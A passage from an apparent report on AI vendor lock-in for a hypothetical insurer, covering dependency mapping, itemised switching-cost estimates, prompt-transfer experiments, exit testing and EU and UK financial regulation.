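A firm with hundreds of dependencies has to decide which to deal with first. Shelby's Criticality-Substitutability Matrix, published in July 2026, sorts them by criticality and substitutability. Criticality is high or low, depending on how much the AI contributes to an important service and how far its failure would push that service towards its impact tolerance. Substitutability has the three classes already described: substitutable, degradable and irreducible. The two ratings together produce four tiers.

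| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Seek assurance from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for working with the AI degraded or absent, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it and watch for its spread into critical services |
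| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

Of Shelby's three cases, the customer-service assistant, which has a staffed contact centre, falls in Tier 2. The payment-monitoring model, which no longer has its old rules engine, falls in Tier 1. The firm could improve the model's position by maintaining fallback rules.

In the remaining case, one provider supplies the assistant, several internal tools and a system that analyses documents from new customers. Each use may not be critical by itself, but a failure at the provider would disrupt all of them at once. The matrix rates dependencies one by one, so Shelby adds a separate step for assessing the provider as a whole. The firm can quantify that assessment with cut sets by counting the services that each supplier could stop on its own. For the insurer, the count is three for C, two for P, one for V and none for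 Q.

Shelby proposes the matrix as a qualitative tool and reports no trial of it in a working firm. He suggests a numerical score for the time and effort of substitution as future work. Until someone develops one, two assessors could easily disagree about what counts as "acceptable effort". For example, the insurer's register lists Q as an alternative for mail sorting but describes the change as highly complex, so one assessor might choose Tier 1 and another Tier 2. The tier also depends on what fails, because Q is an alternative if P shuts down but not if C does. It would help a firm using the matrix to record, next to each tier, the failure it had in mind.

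### What audits of AI systems cover

Davis and colleagues looked for AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together. They started with 4,259 documents and kept 58. They searched the databases in November 2024, so the review covers little of the more recent work.

They distinguish three kinds of connection, and the insurer has examples of each. The first is between components of one AI system, as when scanning software passes a letter to the model. The second is between an AI system and its surroundings, as when handlers use its suggestions. The third is between separate AI systems, as when V builds a fraud checker on top of P's model.

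Nearly two thirds of the 58 documents proposed an auditing method rather than applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, whereas in aerospace, the review's comparison, independent auditors follow set standards. Only about a quarter involved outside vendors. Providers and the firms that build on their models rarely worked together to trace the whole chain between them, so an audit of this kind could easily miss the link between V and P. Some research outside the 58 does examine such links. Davis and colleagues cite work by Hopkins and colleagues that models AI supply chains as directed graphs and measures how a provider's changes affect the systems built on its model.

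The audits most often examined technical performance, which came up in 69% of the documents, while 10.3% checked whether the connections between parts were compatible. The ten most common qualities do not include how easily a firm could replace or remove a part.

### What the graph leaves out

An arrow shows that a link exists, but not how much work would stop without it. Under the graph's rules, losing P stops claims payment, but if somebody sorted the mail, the insurer's handlers could still settle half of the day's claims. *BSODiag* (2025), which deals with server outages in large clouds, similarly criticizes yes-or-no links for not showing how strongly one failure spreads to another. *AID* tries to predict the intensity of each dependency for this reason.

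The number of calls, which the logs already contain, can be a badly misleading measure of how intensely a workflow depends on a model. A model might polish the greetings in 10,000 letters a day and approve a single batch of payments, and customers would care only about the payments. To measure how much work depends on a link, evaluators have to remove the model and count the tasks affected.

Even complete tracing misses rare paths that aren't used while it runs. If the insurer sends claims to a cheaper model only when a storm brings in 5,000 in a day, a graph made from a month without such a storm will omit that model. The code scan may find it, so the scan is worth keeping even after tracing works well.

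Dependency graphs also go out of date. Google found that it could not infer all the dependencies between its services from configuration files, because the dependencies kept changing while the services ran. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) describes the same difficulty in systems made of many small services. If V quietly moves its fraud checker from P to Q in March, a graph from January will still show that fraud screening stops without P, when it now stops without Q. The insurer can refresh the log-based parts of the graph every night, but few firms will repeat their interviews that often.

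Arrows that lead to people are the least reliable. Suppose a manager says that team H could sort the mail by hand. Mail sorting now needs P or H, and the cut sets for claims payment change from {P} and {C} to {P, H} and {C, H}. According to the map, no single failure can stop claims payment any more. But that improvement depends entirely on the arrow to H, which may represent a fallback that nobody has tried.

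### The early sign

Comparing graphs over time shows when a service has lost an alternative, because its cut set shrinks from two failures to one. Traffic to the alternative usually falls first, which gives a warning. Suppose provider Q drafts 30% of the insurer's letters in January, 5% in June and none from August. The cut set is still {P, Q}, because the connection to Q exists. In October the key for Q expires and nobody renews it. Now a failure of P alone can stop letter drafting, and the number of services that P can stop on its own rises from two to three. An alert for any alternative that has carried no real work for 30 days would have reached the insurer at the end of August, while the key was still valid.

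To gauge how hard it would be to remove the model rather than replace it, the insurer can count the claims whose traces contain no call to a model, since handlers probably settled most of those without AI. The count will be somewhat too high, because a handler may have used a chatbot that the tracing doesn't cover, but the trend is still informative. If the count falls from 200 claims a day to 20 over a year, the 25 handlers are each settling, on average, less than one claim a day without the model.

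## Estimating the cost of switching

A dependency graph shows the hypothetical insurer which services would stop without provider P, but not what leaving P would cost. To estimate that cost, someone has to list the work an exit would require and price each item. The estimate is useful even if the insurer never leaves, because it shows how much P could raise its price before leaving became cheaper than staying.

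### How switching costs affect prices

Klemperer (2005) explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that a switching cost arises whenever a buyer makes an investment that is specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. Learning a software package is one of his examples. Sellers can also create switching costs on purpose, as airlines do with frequent-flyer programmes.

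Once a buyer has invested in a seller's product, the seller can charge more without losing the customer. Sellers anticipate this, so they compete for new customers with cheap introductory offers and recover the money later. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly repays the buyer for the later high price. But most models are less favourable to the buyer. Sellers that already have captive customers gain less from competing for each other's customers, and buyers who expect to be locked in respond less to a price cut today, so sellers have less reason to offer one. Farrell and Klemperer judge that switching costs are on balance more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Klemperer found little convincing evidence for this from real markets when he wrote, though a few laboratory experiments suggested that switching costs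 raise profits.

The problem comes from what contracts don't cover. P's contract may fix the fee for a year, while the insurer's software and instructions for the model will last much longer. The contract may also include few terms on quality, so P could keep the fee unchanged and give slower or worse answers. If P had to charge all customers the same price, a steep increase would deter new ones, but a provider that negotiates separately with each large customer doesn't face that restraint.

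Burnham, Frels and Mahajan (2003) sort consumer switching costs into three types: procedural, financial and relational. For the insurer, rewriting software is a procedural cost and forfeiting a volume discount is a financial one. Losing touch with the engineers at P who know its systems would be a relational cost. The typology is a useful check on engineers' estimates, which can easily include only procedural costs.

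### Pricing each part

Suppose the insurer wants to move all its work from provider P to provider Q. An engineer costs 2,500 euros a week. A claims handler costs 50,000 euros a year, or 200 euros for each of 250 working days. The quantities in the table are invented.

| Part of the cost | How the insurer prices it | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 12 engineer-weeks to find every use of P's model | 30,000 |
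| Integration code | 40 engineer-weeks | 100,000 |
| Prompt rework and re-evaluation | 40 engineer-weeks and 150 handler-days | 130,000 |
| Fine-tuned model | 12 engineer-weeks and 100 handler-days | 50,000 |
| Regenerated embeddings | 8 engineer-weeks | 20,000 |
| Recertification | An outside assessor's fee | 60,000 |
| Retraining | 25 handlers for 4 days | 20,000 |
| Parallel running | 3 extra months of P's fee | 100,000 |
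| Lost output | 6,000 claims at 15 euros each | 90,000 |
| **Total** | | **600,000** |

Discovery costs less if the insurer already has an up-to-date dependency graph. Integration code, which sends claims to the model and handles its answers, takes longer to rewrite if it uses features that only P offers.

Prompts are the written instructions that the software sends to the model with each claim. The insurer has 40 prompts and allows an engineer one week to adapt each one. Experienced handlers then grade the new model's answers on a set of old claims. The insurer can reuse that set the next time it changes models, so a second switch should cost less.

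A fine-tuned model has had extra training on the deployer's own examples. The insurer probably can't take its tuned version of P's model to Q, but it can take the examples if it kept them. If it didn't, handlers have to produce new ones. Running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, avoids part of this problem, but the consultancy BCG warns that it can create new dependencies on a particular model version, the tuning process and the team that runs the model.

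Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and software compares them to find similar documents. The insurer uses them to find past claims that resemble a new one. Embeddings from P's model can't be compared with those from Q's, so the insurer has to process its whole archive again after switching. The computing may be cheap, since five million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost 500 euros at 10 cents per million tokens. Most of the cost comes from rebuilding the search and checking that it still finds the right claims.

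Recertification means repeating any approval that was specific to the old model. During parallel running, P and Q process the same claims for three months so that staff can compare the results, and the extra cost is P's fee. The figure for lost output is based on the assumption that handlers settle 10% fewer claims for 60 working days while they get used to the new model. The 6,000 claims left over go to temporary handlers, who each settle 20 claims a day and cost 300 euros a day.

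Prompts, parallel running and lost output account for 320,000 euros, more than half of the total. All three costs depend on how well Q's model does the insurer's work, which the insurer can't learn from a spreadsheet. If each were twice as high as expected, the total would be 920,000 euros. The insurer could replace these guesses with measurements by testing Q's model on real claims.

Other costs are hard to price. BCG describes a "cognitive lock-in", in which a company builds so much of its data and working knowledge into one AI system that changing it becomes prohibitively difficult. The signs it lists include teams that can no longer explain the reasons for a decision, and teams that plan around what the model does well instead of what the business needs. BCG puts no figure on this cost, but the insurer could count how often handlers can justify a settlement without quoting the model.

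A fixed percentage of the original build cost would be a poor guide to the insurer's switching cost, because parallel running and lost output depend on how much work the system does now. One rule of thumb puts the cost of switching at 19 to 34% of the build cost. If the insurer's system had cost 900,000 euros to build, that rule would predict a switching cost of 171,000 to 306,000 euros, at most about half of the itemised estimate. None of the research on prompts or markets discussed below contains such a percentage, and the claim should count as unsupported until someone produces the data behind it.

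### What the estimate implies

Suppose Q offers the same service for the 400,000 euros a year that P charges, and the insurer plans three years ahead and ignores interest. The insurer would then accept a price rise from P of up to 600,000 ÷ 3 = 200,000 euros a year, half its current bill, before switching. Interest raises this limit, because the insurer pays for the switch now and saves money later. At 8% a year, with the savings arriving at the end of each year, the limit is about 233,000 euros a year.

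Q can lower this figure by paying part of the insurer's switching cost. If Q offered 150,000 euros of free engineering help, the insurer would leave over any rise of more than 150,000 euros a year.

When P retires the model that the insurer uses, the insurer must rework its prompts, tune a new model and repeat its certification even if it stays with P, at a cost of up to 240,000 euros. Moving to Q would then cost only 360,000 euros more than staying, so the annual price rise the insurer would accept before leaving falls to 120,000 euros. A model's retirement may therefore be the cheapest time to leave, provided the notice period is long enough for the work.

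Removal costs much more. To return to its old staff of 50, the insurer must hire 25 handlers at 50,000 euros each, or 1.25 million euros a year. Saving P's fee reduces the net cost to 850,000 euros a year. If hiring and training take four months, the insurer also pays the new handlers about 417,000 euros before they replace the model.

That estimate assumes a planned removal. If the insurer had to switch the model off at once, the backlog would grow by 500 claims a day and reach about 40,000 after 80 working days.

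Replacement also protects the insurer from fee increases in a way that removal doesn't. As long as Q is available, P can't charge much more than 600,000 euros a year. Without any alternative model, the insurer could only threaten to work without AI, which over three years would be worthwhile only if P's fee rose above about 1.39 million euros a year.

### Experiments on moving prompts

Researchers have tested part of the insurer's table directly, by tuning prompts for one model and running them on another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, define a transfer gap:

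transfer gap = new model's score with the old model's best prompt − new model's score with its own best prompt

On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.70% with the best prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.47% with its own best prompt, a gap of almost 11 points. The gap was only 2.44 points when GPT-5 used Llama's best prompt instead of its own.

A system can show a transfer gap and still perform better after the switch. When Wang and colleagues moved prompts unchanged from GPT-4o to o3, a stronger OpenAI model, the HumanEval score rose from 91.10% to 92.27%, and the score on a set of harder programming problems rose from 5.45% to 48.61%. Moving the HumanEval prompt to Llama instead cut the score from 91.10% to 68.70%. Whether Q's model is as capable as P's probably matters more to the insurer than whether the prompts fit it perfectly.

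Wang and colleagues also built a tool to adapt the prompts. It finds the best prompts for each model on a set of practice tasks, has a language model describe how the two sets differ, and uses that description to rewrite prompts for new tasks. With the rewritten prompt, Llama scored 79.88% on HumanEval, recovering half the loss. But when they switched only the planning agent in a four-agent system to Llama, rewriting its prompt lowered the system's score from 92.07% to 87.20%. The insurer would therefore have to grade answers from rewritten prompts too. Most of the experiments involved programming with models from 2024 and 2025, and several of the team work at Accenture, which builds AI systems for clients.

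Newer experiments on moving prompts between models give mixed results. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested four models on four kinds of software task. Advice drawn from a model's own reasoning raised its score by 3.5 points on average, while advice drawn from another model raised it by 1.3. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved chess puzzle prompts between 49 pairs of models. Scores rose for 31 pairs, fell for 16 and stayed the same for two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts among eleven models on a language reasoning test, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.

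The studies use different baselines, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues compare a borrowed prompt with the best one found for the new model, so the borrowed prompt will nearly always score lower. The chess study and *Surrogate Fidelity* compare it with the new model's ordinary starting score, so it can score higher or lower. The insurer needs to make a third comparison, running its own claims through its present system and through the same prompts on Q's model.

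Averages can also hide complete failures. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts as far as possible for each model, then tested the shortened prompts on the other models. One prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five others. The larger Qwen-2.5-72b scored an average of 95.4% on prompts shortened for other models. An insurer that trimmed its prompts to save tokens might therefore face more rework when switching models than one that left them long.

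Prompts written for one model don't always work as well on another from the same provider. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Voronov and colleagues that the best prompt templates do not carry over even within one family of models. But in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions learned on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%.

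The insurer would also want to know whether a new model follows its rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often AI agents kept to their rules under pressure. The three models tested complied 93.8% to 97.1% of the time, so changing the model shifted compliance by at most 3.3 points. If each of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims involved one such rule, a drop of 3.3 points would mean 33 more violations a day.

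Automation may make prompt rework much cheaper. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that automatically translated prompts matched expert-written ones with 97% less manual iteration, in tests on 128,000 labelled examples. Instructions about meaning carried over reliably, but rules about answer format still had to be adapted for each provider. If the insurer cut its engineers' time on prompts by 97%, it would save 97,000 euros, leaving a switching cost of 503,000 euros.

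### What buyers actually do

If switching costs were low, buyers should split their work among several models or change models often. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) looked for both patterns in usage records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. Two of the researchers work at Microsoft.

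On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting with the others. The sample consists mostly of OpenAI's models, so a firm could count as using more than one model while depending on a single developer. The figures therefore probably overstate how many firms had a second provider ready.

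Buyers on OpenRouter moved much faster. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of traffic, and none of them had existed in February. But much of the movement was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' leading models lost little. The top position passed between Anthropic, Google and xAI during the year, but total traffic cannot show whether existing customers switched or new ones arrived.

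OpenRouter is an unusual market because technical barriers to switching are relatively low, which is partly why Lisk (2026) studied it in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*. It is also small, with just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Its records show how buyers behave once someone else has solved most of the integration problem. OpenRouter charges 5.5% on credit purchases, which would be 22,000 euros a year on an annual bill of 400,000 euros. Over three years the insurer would pay 66,000 euros to reduce an integration cost of 100,000 euros, and it would also depend on OpenRouter.

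Listed prices show little sign of the "bargains-then-ripoffs" pattern, in which sellers attract customers with low prices and raise them once the customers are locked in. In the records that Demirer and colleagues collected, developers of closed models seldom changed a model's price after release and often priced its successor at about the same level. But these records don't include the discounts that large customers negotiate, and Farrell and Klemperer expect the pattern to be clearest where prices are individually negotiated.

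*Up the Stack*, an essay on the business of AI, argues that models are largely undifferentiated and that switching costs are low today. It predicts that the risk of lock-in will grow as AI companies sell more than access to a model. The insurer's table assumes that the insurer owns its claims software and rents only the model. If the insurer also bought that software from P, switching would take more work, because it would have to export its records and rebuild the way claims move between handlers.

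### How lock-in can weaken monitoring

High switching costs may also make a system less safe while the deployer is still using it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, describe how this could happen in a mathematical model with a vendor, a deployer and a regulator:

1. The vendor chooses how open its system is to inspection, *t*, and how much effort to put into preventing harm, *e*.
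2. The deployer adopts the system if *t* meets a minimum standard, then chooses how closely to monitor it, *m*.
3. Harm occurs with probability *θ* − *e*, where *θ* is the risk without any prevention. Inspection and monitoring both make it more likely that evidence comes to light, and the regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence.

Monitoring costs the deployer money. It pays off because evidence lets the deployer recover part of its loss from the vendor, but the deployer recovers less if it can't credibly threaten to leave. Burnat and Davidson represent this by dividing the recoverable share by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost. In their worked example, *θ* is 0.6, the minimum for *t* is 0.2 and the other constants are 1. Without independent audits, the deployer and the vendor settle on the values that satisfy

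- monitoring: *m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) ÷ (1 + *s*)
- prevention: *e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) ÷ (1 + *m*)

As the switching cost *s* rises, the deployer monitors less. This produces less evidence, so the vendor expects smaller penalties and puts less effort into prevention. The deployer still formally complies because it meets the minimum standard for inspection.

| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Monitoring *m* | Prevention *e* | Probability of harm |
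|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower lock-in, no independent audit | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower lock-in with a strong independent audit | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

With no switching cost, the same equations still give a probability of harm of about 0.21. This fits Burnat and Davidson's description of lock-in as amplifying the problem without being its only cause. An independent audit has a larger effect in the example because it produces evidence without relying on the deployer. Monitoring falls to zero in the last row because there is no harm left to find.

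The numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real firms, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that a deployer monitors only to recover its losses from the vendor. The insurer has another reason to monitor, because a handler who spots a wrong settlement can correct it before the customer is paid. A locked-in insurer might even check more carefully, since it can't get rid of a bad AI system. The argument is stronger for faults that only P can repair. If the insurer finds that the system misreads a certain kind of medical report, it can complain, but P has less reason to act on a complaint from a customer who can't leave.

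Researchers could test this mechanism by comparing deployers that have high switching costs with those that have low ones. For each deployer, they could measure how many staff hours go into checking the model and how long the provider takes to fix the faults the deployer reports.

### When a high switching cost is worth paying

Some switching costs come from choices that make a system more useful. Tuning a model to the insurer's claims makes it better suited to the insurer's work but harder to replace. An insurer that minimised its switching costs might end up with a system that worked poorly on every provider's model.

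This objection is right about many individual decisions, and the insurer can use its estimates to tell which ones. Suppose a specialised feature costs *c* to build, brings a benefit of *b* a year for *T* years and adds *d* to the switching cost. If the chance of leaving during that time is *q*, the feature is worth having when

*b* × *T* > *c* + *q* × *d*

Suppose the tuned model lets handlers settle 20 more claims a day. At 5 euros of handler time per claim, that is worth 25,000 euros a year, or 75,000 over three years. Tuning costs 50,000 euros, and the insurer would have to spend another 50,000 to repeat it for a new provider. Tuning is worth the cost if the chance of leaving within three years is below one half.

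Low early prices may also compensate the insurer for being locked in later, as in the simplest models Klemperer describes. To judge whether they do, the insurer has to estimate its switching cost before it signs. A first-year discount of 200,000 euros would cover only one year of the largest price rise the insurer would later accept.

The objection is weaker where safety is concerned, because customers with unpaid claims would bear part of the cost of a forced exit. They had no say in the agreement between the insurer and P, so a switching cost that is fair to both companies can still be too high for them.

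### Repeating the estimate every quarter

A series of estimates made in the same way can reveal a trend even if each one is badly wrong. The insurer should keep its unit prices fixed so that the total changes only when the dependency does. An extra prompt, for example, always adds 3,250 euros. Between April and July, the insurer adds a fine-tuned model, and six handlers leave and are not replaced.

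| Month | Prompts | Fine-tuned model | Cost of replacement (euros) | Yearly price rise it would accept (euros) | Handlers employed | Extra wages a year for removal (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 16 | No | 472,000 | 157,000 | 31 | 950,000 |
| April | 24 | No | 498,000 | 166,000 | 29 | 1,050,000 |
| July | 32 | Yes | 574,000 | 191,000 | 27 | 1,150,000 |
| October | 40 | Yes | 600,000 | 200,000 | 25 | 1,250,000 |

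Over nine months, the cost of replacing P rises by 27% and the extra wages needed for removal rise by 32%. P's invoice hasn't changed, so without these estimates the insurer might not notice either increase until P proposed a new price.

A rise in the estimate from one quarter to the next is the early sign, and the insurer can decide in advance how large a rise matters. Suppose its board sets a limit of 175,000 euros on the yearly price rise it would have to accept. The July estimate exceeds that limit. If the contract is up for renewal in January, the insurer has about six months to negotiate a price cap or prepare Q's model while P still has a reason to compete.

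The figures for removal are less reliable as a warning because they depend on every handler still being able to settle 20 claims a day without the model. If handlers are out of practice and manage only 15, the insurer needs 67 of them instead of 50, and the October figure rises from 1.25 million to 2.1 million euros a year. The insurer would have to watch its handlers work without the model to know which figure is right.

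## Exit tests: rehearsing a change of provider

An exit test lets the hypothetical insurer replace the guesses in its cost estimate with measurements. The insurer rehearses all or part of the move from provider P to provider Q and judges the result against criteria it set beforehand.

### What an exit plan contains

The rehearsal follows a written exit plan. The European Central Bank's *Guide on outsourcing cloud services to cloud service providers* (ECB, 2025) says such a plan should include at least the critical milestones, the tasks, the skills they require, and rough estimates of time and cost. It also recommends a list of qualified alternative providers, and time estimates based on how much data has to move and by what method.

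The insurer's plan would name the person who can decide to leave and the events that should prompt the decision, such as the error rate or price reaching a set level. It would list the steps in order: export the prompts, logs and training examples from P's systems, connect the claims software to Q, grade Q's answers, train the handlers, switch over, and get written confirmation that P has deleted the insurer's data. Each step needs a named person and a number of days, and the total must be less than the 90 days' notice that P must give under the insurer's contract.

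### From reading the plan to switching over

**Desk review.** Someone who didn't write the plan checks it against the contract, the dependency register and the dependency graph. The reviewer might find that the plan takes 120 days, or that it omits a program that calls P, but can't tell from the plan whether Q's model is any good.

**Tabletop exercise.** The people named in the plan talk through a scenario, for example that P will close the insurer's account in 90 days. An organiser adds complications, such as the absence of the one engineer who knows the mail software. The exercise tends to expose gaps between teams. Two departments may each expect the other to export the prompts, or nobody may have the authority to sign a contract with Q. The exercise does not test people's predictions of how long their own work would take.

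**Past cases.** Q's model processes claims that the insurer has already settled, and experienced handlers grade its answers alongside P's without knowing which is which. Comparing Q's answers only with the recorded settlements would count some of P's mistakes as correct, because handlers reached those settlements with P's help. This is the cheapest test that gives any evidence about quality. It does not show how Q performs on a busy day, and old files can be easier than new ones because they already contain the documents that customers sent late.

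**Parallel running.** Q receives a copy of each claim as it arrives, and the software stores Q's answers without showing them to anyone. The insurer now learns how often Q responds too slowly, refuses a request or returns an answer in the wrong format. It doesn't learn whether handlers would work as fast with Q as with P, because they still see only P's suggestions.

In a partial-traffic test, the insurer sends a tenth of its claims to Q for three months, and handlers use Q's answers. The software should choose those claims at random, because Q will look better than it is if managers send it the simple ones. This is the first test that measures lost output and complaints, and the first in which Q's mistakes harm customers. The insurer therefore needs to get any outside approval before the test begins and have a quick way to return claims to P. The test doesn't show whether Q can handle all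 the claims.

In a **full cutover**, the insurer sends every claim to Q for a week and disables its own keys for P. If the keys stayed active, a forgotten program could keep calling P unnoticed. The test also shows whether Q's usage limits allow 1,000 claims a day. Even this test doesn't cover vendor V's fraud checker, which reaches P through V's own account and would keep working.

At the unit prices used earlier, each successive test might add the following to the insurer's costs. The quantities are invented.

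| Test | What the insurer pays for | Extra cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Desk review | 1 engineer-week | 2,500 |
| Tabletop exercise | 5 engineers and 5 handlers for a day, 1 engineer-week to prepare | 6,000 |
| Past cases | 8 adapted prompts, 100 handler-days to grade 2,000 claims on both models, Q's fee | 43,000 |
| Parallel running | The other 32 prompts, integration code, fine-tuned model, embeddings, Q's fee for a month | 283,000 |
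| Part of the traffic | Outside approval, training for 3 handlers, lost output, Q's fee | 81,000 |
| Full cutover | Training for the other 22 handlers, a week's lost output, Q's fee | 33,000 |
| **Total** | | **448,500** |

About 350,000 euros of that pays for things a real exit would need anyway, such as prompts that work on Q's model and software that connects to it, so the total is less prohibitive than it looks next to a switching cost of 600,000 euros. As long as the insurer keeps them up to date, leaving P would cost about 250,000 euros, and the largest yearly price rise the insurer would accept before leaving would fall from 200,000 euros to about 83,000. Only about 100,000 euros goes on testing itself, and an insurer that can't afford that could run the later tests on one type of claim.

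### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, expects firms to define a successful exit by measurable criteria. The PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management*, a supervisory statement known as SS2/21, gives cost, functionality, time and the firm's impact tolerances as examples. The insurer might choose these:

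| Criterion | Threshold | Where the insurer first measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cutover | 90 days from the decision to leave | Full cutover |
| Quality | Error rate no more than 4 percentage points above P's | Past cases |
| Cost | 600,000 euros | Parallel running for the engineering, part of the traffic for lost output |
| Data recovered | Every prompt, log and training example, in a form Q's system can read | Past cases, if the insurer exports them from P's systems for the test |

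The insurer should set the quality margin before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, managers could choose a margin that supports the decision they already prefer, such as rejecting a 2-point drop to stay with P or accepting a 5-point drop to leave. A 4-point margin allows up to 40 more wrong answers a day on 1,000 claims, and the insurer would have to believe that its handlers can catch most of them.

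### The insurer's trial

Suppose the insurer gives P's model 500 old claims and Q's model another 500. P's model makes an error on 4% and Q's on 6%. The difference is 2 percentage points, half the permitted margin, so the insurer could easily record a pass.

Chance could have produced much of that difference, though. If *p* and *q* are the two error rates and each model processes *n* claims, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

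*q* − *p* ± 1.96 × √( (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) ÷ *n* )

If the insurer repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. Q passes if the whole interval is below 4 points and fails if the whole interval is above 4. With 500 claims each, the interval runs from about −0.7 to 4.7. Because this range includes 4, Q neither passes nor fails, and its model could be slightly better than P's or too poor to use.

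| Claims used | 95% interval (points) | Is Q worse than P? | Is Q within the 4-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 for each model, all different | −0.7 to 4.7 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2,000 for each model, all different | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| The same 500 for both models | 0.3 to 3.7 | Yes | Yes |

With 2,000 claims each, Q is worse than P but still good enough. If the board had set a margin of 3 points instead of 4, 2,000 claims would be too few to tell whether Q is good enough, and the insurer would need about 3,650 for each model.

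The last row shows a way to get an answer with fewer claims. If both models process the same claims, both fail on the hard ones, and the comparison depends only on the claims that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The row assumes that both models fail on the same 15 claims, that P's model fails alone on 5 and that Q's model fails alone on 15. If their mistakes never coincided, using the same claims would not reduce the number needed.

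An average error rate also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrongly refused hospital bill, so the graders should count serious errors separately. Serious errors may be too rare to appear in the trial. If Q's model makes an error once in 1,000 claims, there is a 61% chance that a trial of 500 claims will miss it, yet in full use it would occur about once a day.

### What financial regulators require

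Article 28(8) of DORA requires financial firms in the European Union to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. Exit plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". DORA ties the amount of testing to the firm's size and risk but doesn't define "sufficiently". The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves.

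The British rules in SS2/21 draw a distinction that matters more for AI, between a planned exit, made for commercial or strategic reasons, and a "stressed exit", for instance after a provider becomes insolvent. The PRA expects plans for both but concentrates on stressed exits, which it treats as a last resort when other continuity measures have failed. It has no preferred method and looks at whether important services continue within their impact tolerances. Firms should take "reasonable steps" to test their plans and manage any risks the test itself creates, such as data theft.

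The ECB's guide is the most specific about how to test. It applies to the banks the ECB supervises directly, so it wouldn't cover the insurer, and it is not legally binding. The ECB considers an in-depth desk review by people who understand cloud technology to be the minimum. It also wants banks to walk through the tasks with the staff who would perform them, periodically test the most critical migration steps, and have someone other than the plan's author verify that the plan is feasible.

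None of the three has an exit-plan provision that calls for a firm to let a second provider do the real work for a while. A firm could reasonably claim to comply after a desk review, a walkthrough and a trial export of its data. That might be adequate for a database, because the firm can check whether a restored copy matches the original. But an AI model can be connected perfectly and still settle claims badly, so regulators who want assurance about AI should ask for at least a test on past cases.

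### What supervisors have found

Supervisors have published more about how hard banks expect exits to be than about how rehearsals went. In the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025), an analysis of contracts at the end of 2023, large banks marked about 82% of their critical outsourcing to external providers as difficult or impossible to substitute, up from about 80% the year before. Of that 82%, they considered 95% difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. The analysis covers all kinds of outsourcing, about half of it in technology, and doesn't single out AI. The ratings are also the banks' own opinions, and a bank that has never tried to leave a provider may just as easily overestimate the difficulty as underestimate it.

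There is little evidence on testing itself. In questionnaires that the ECB collected in early 2023, before DORA applied, some banks reported weaknesses in their contingency and exit plans. In Deloitte's *Survey on DORA*, 25% of respondents named testing continuity plans against a supplier's failure, insolvency or political risk as the hardest duty to meet. Only completing the register was named by more respondents (46%). Only a minority of firms in the British survey described earlier had tested their exit plans for such cloud services.

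Supervisors have started inspecting exit strategies, which may produce better evidence. According to KPMG, which advises banks on such inspections, supervisors have carried out visits focused on DORA in countries including Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece. KPMG lists exit strategies among their main subjects and says they increasingly examine whether arrangements work in practice. If supervisors published the share of plans that failed a live test, the insurer could compare its own result with that figure.

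### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a legal right to switch. As adopted in 2023, it lets providers require at most two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running in the meantime, and from 12 January 2027 it may no longer charge for switching. An exit under the Act could therefore take three months or, in the worst case, nine.

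The switching rules cover "data processing services", which the Act defines by on-demand access to shared computing resources. The definition doesn't mention AI. A model that P runs in a data centre and rents out over the internet seems to fit it, while a model that the insurer downloads and runs on its own machines does not. The Act also exempts services built specially for one customer from some of the duties, and P might argue that this exemption covers a heavily adapted claims system.

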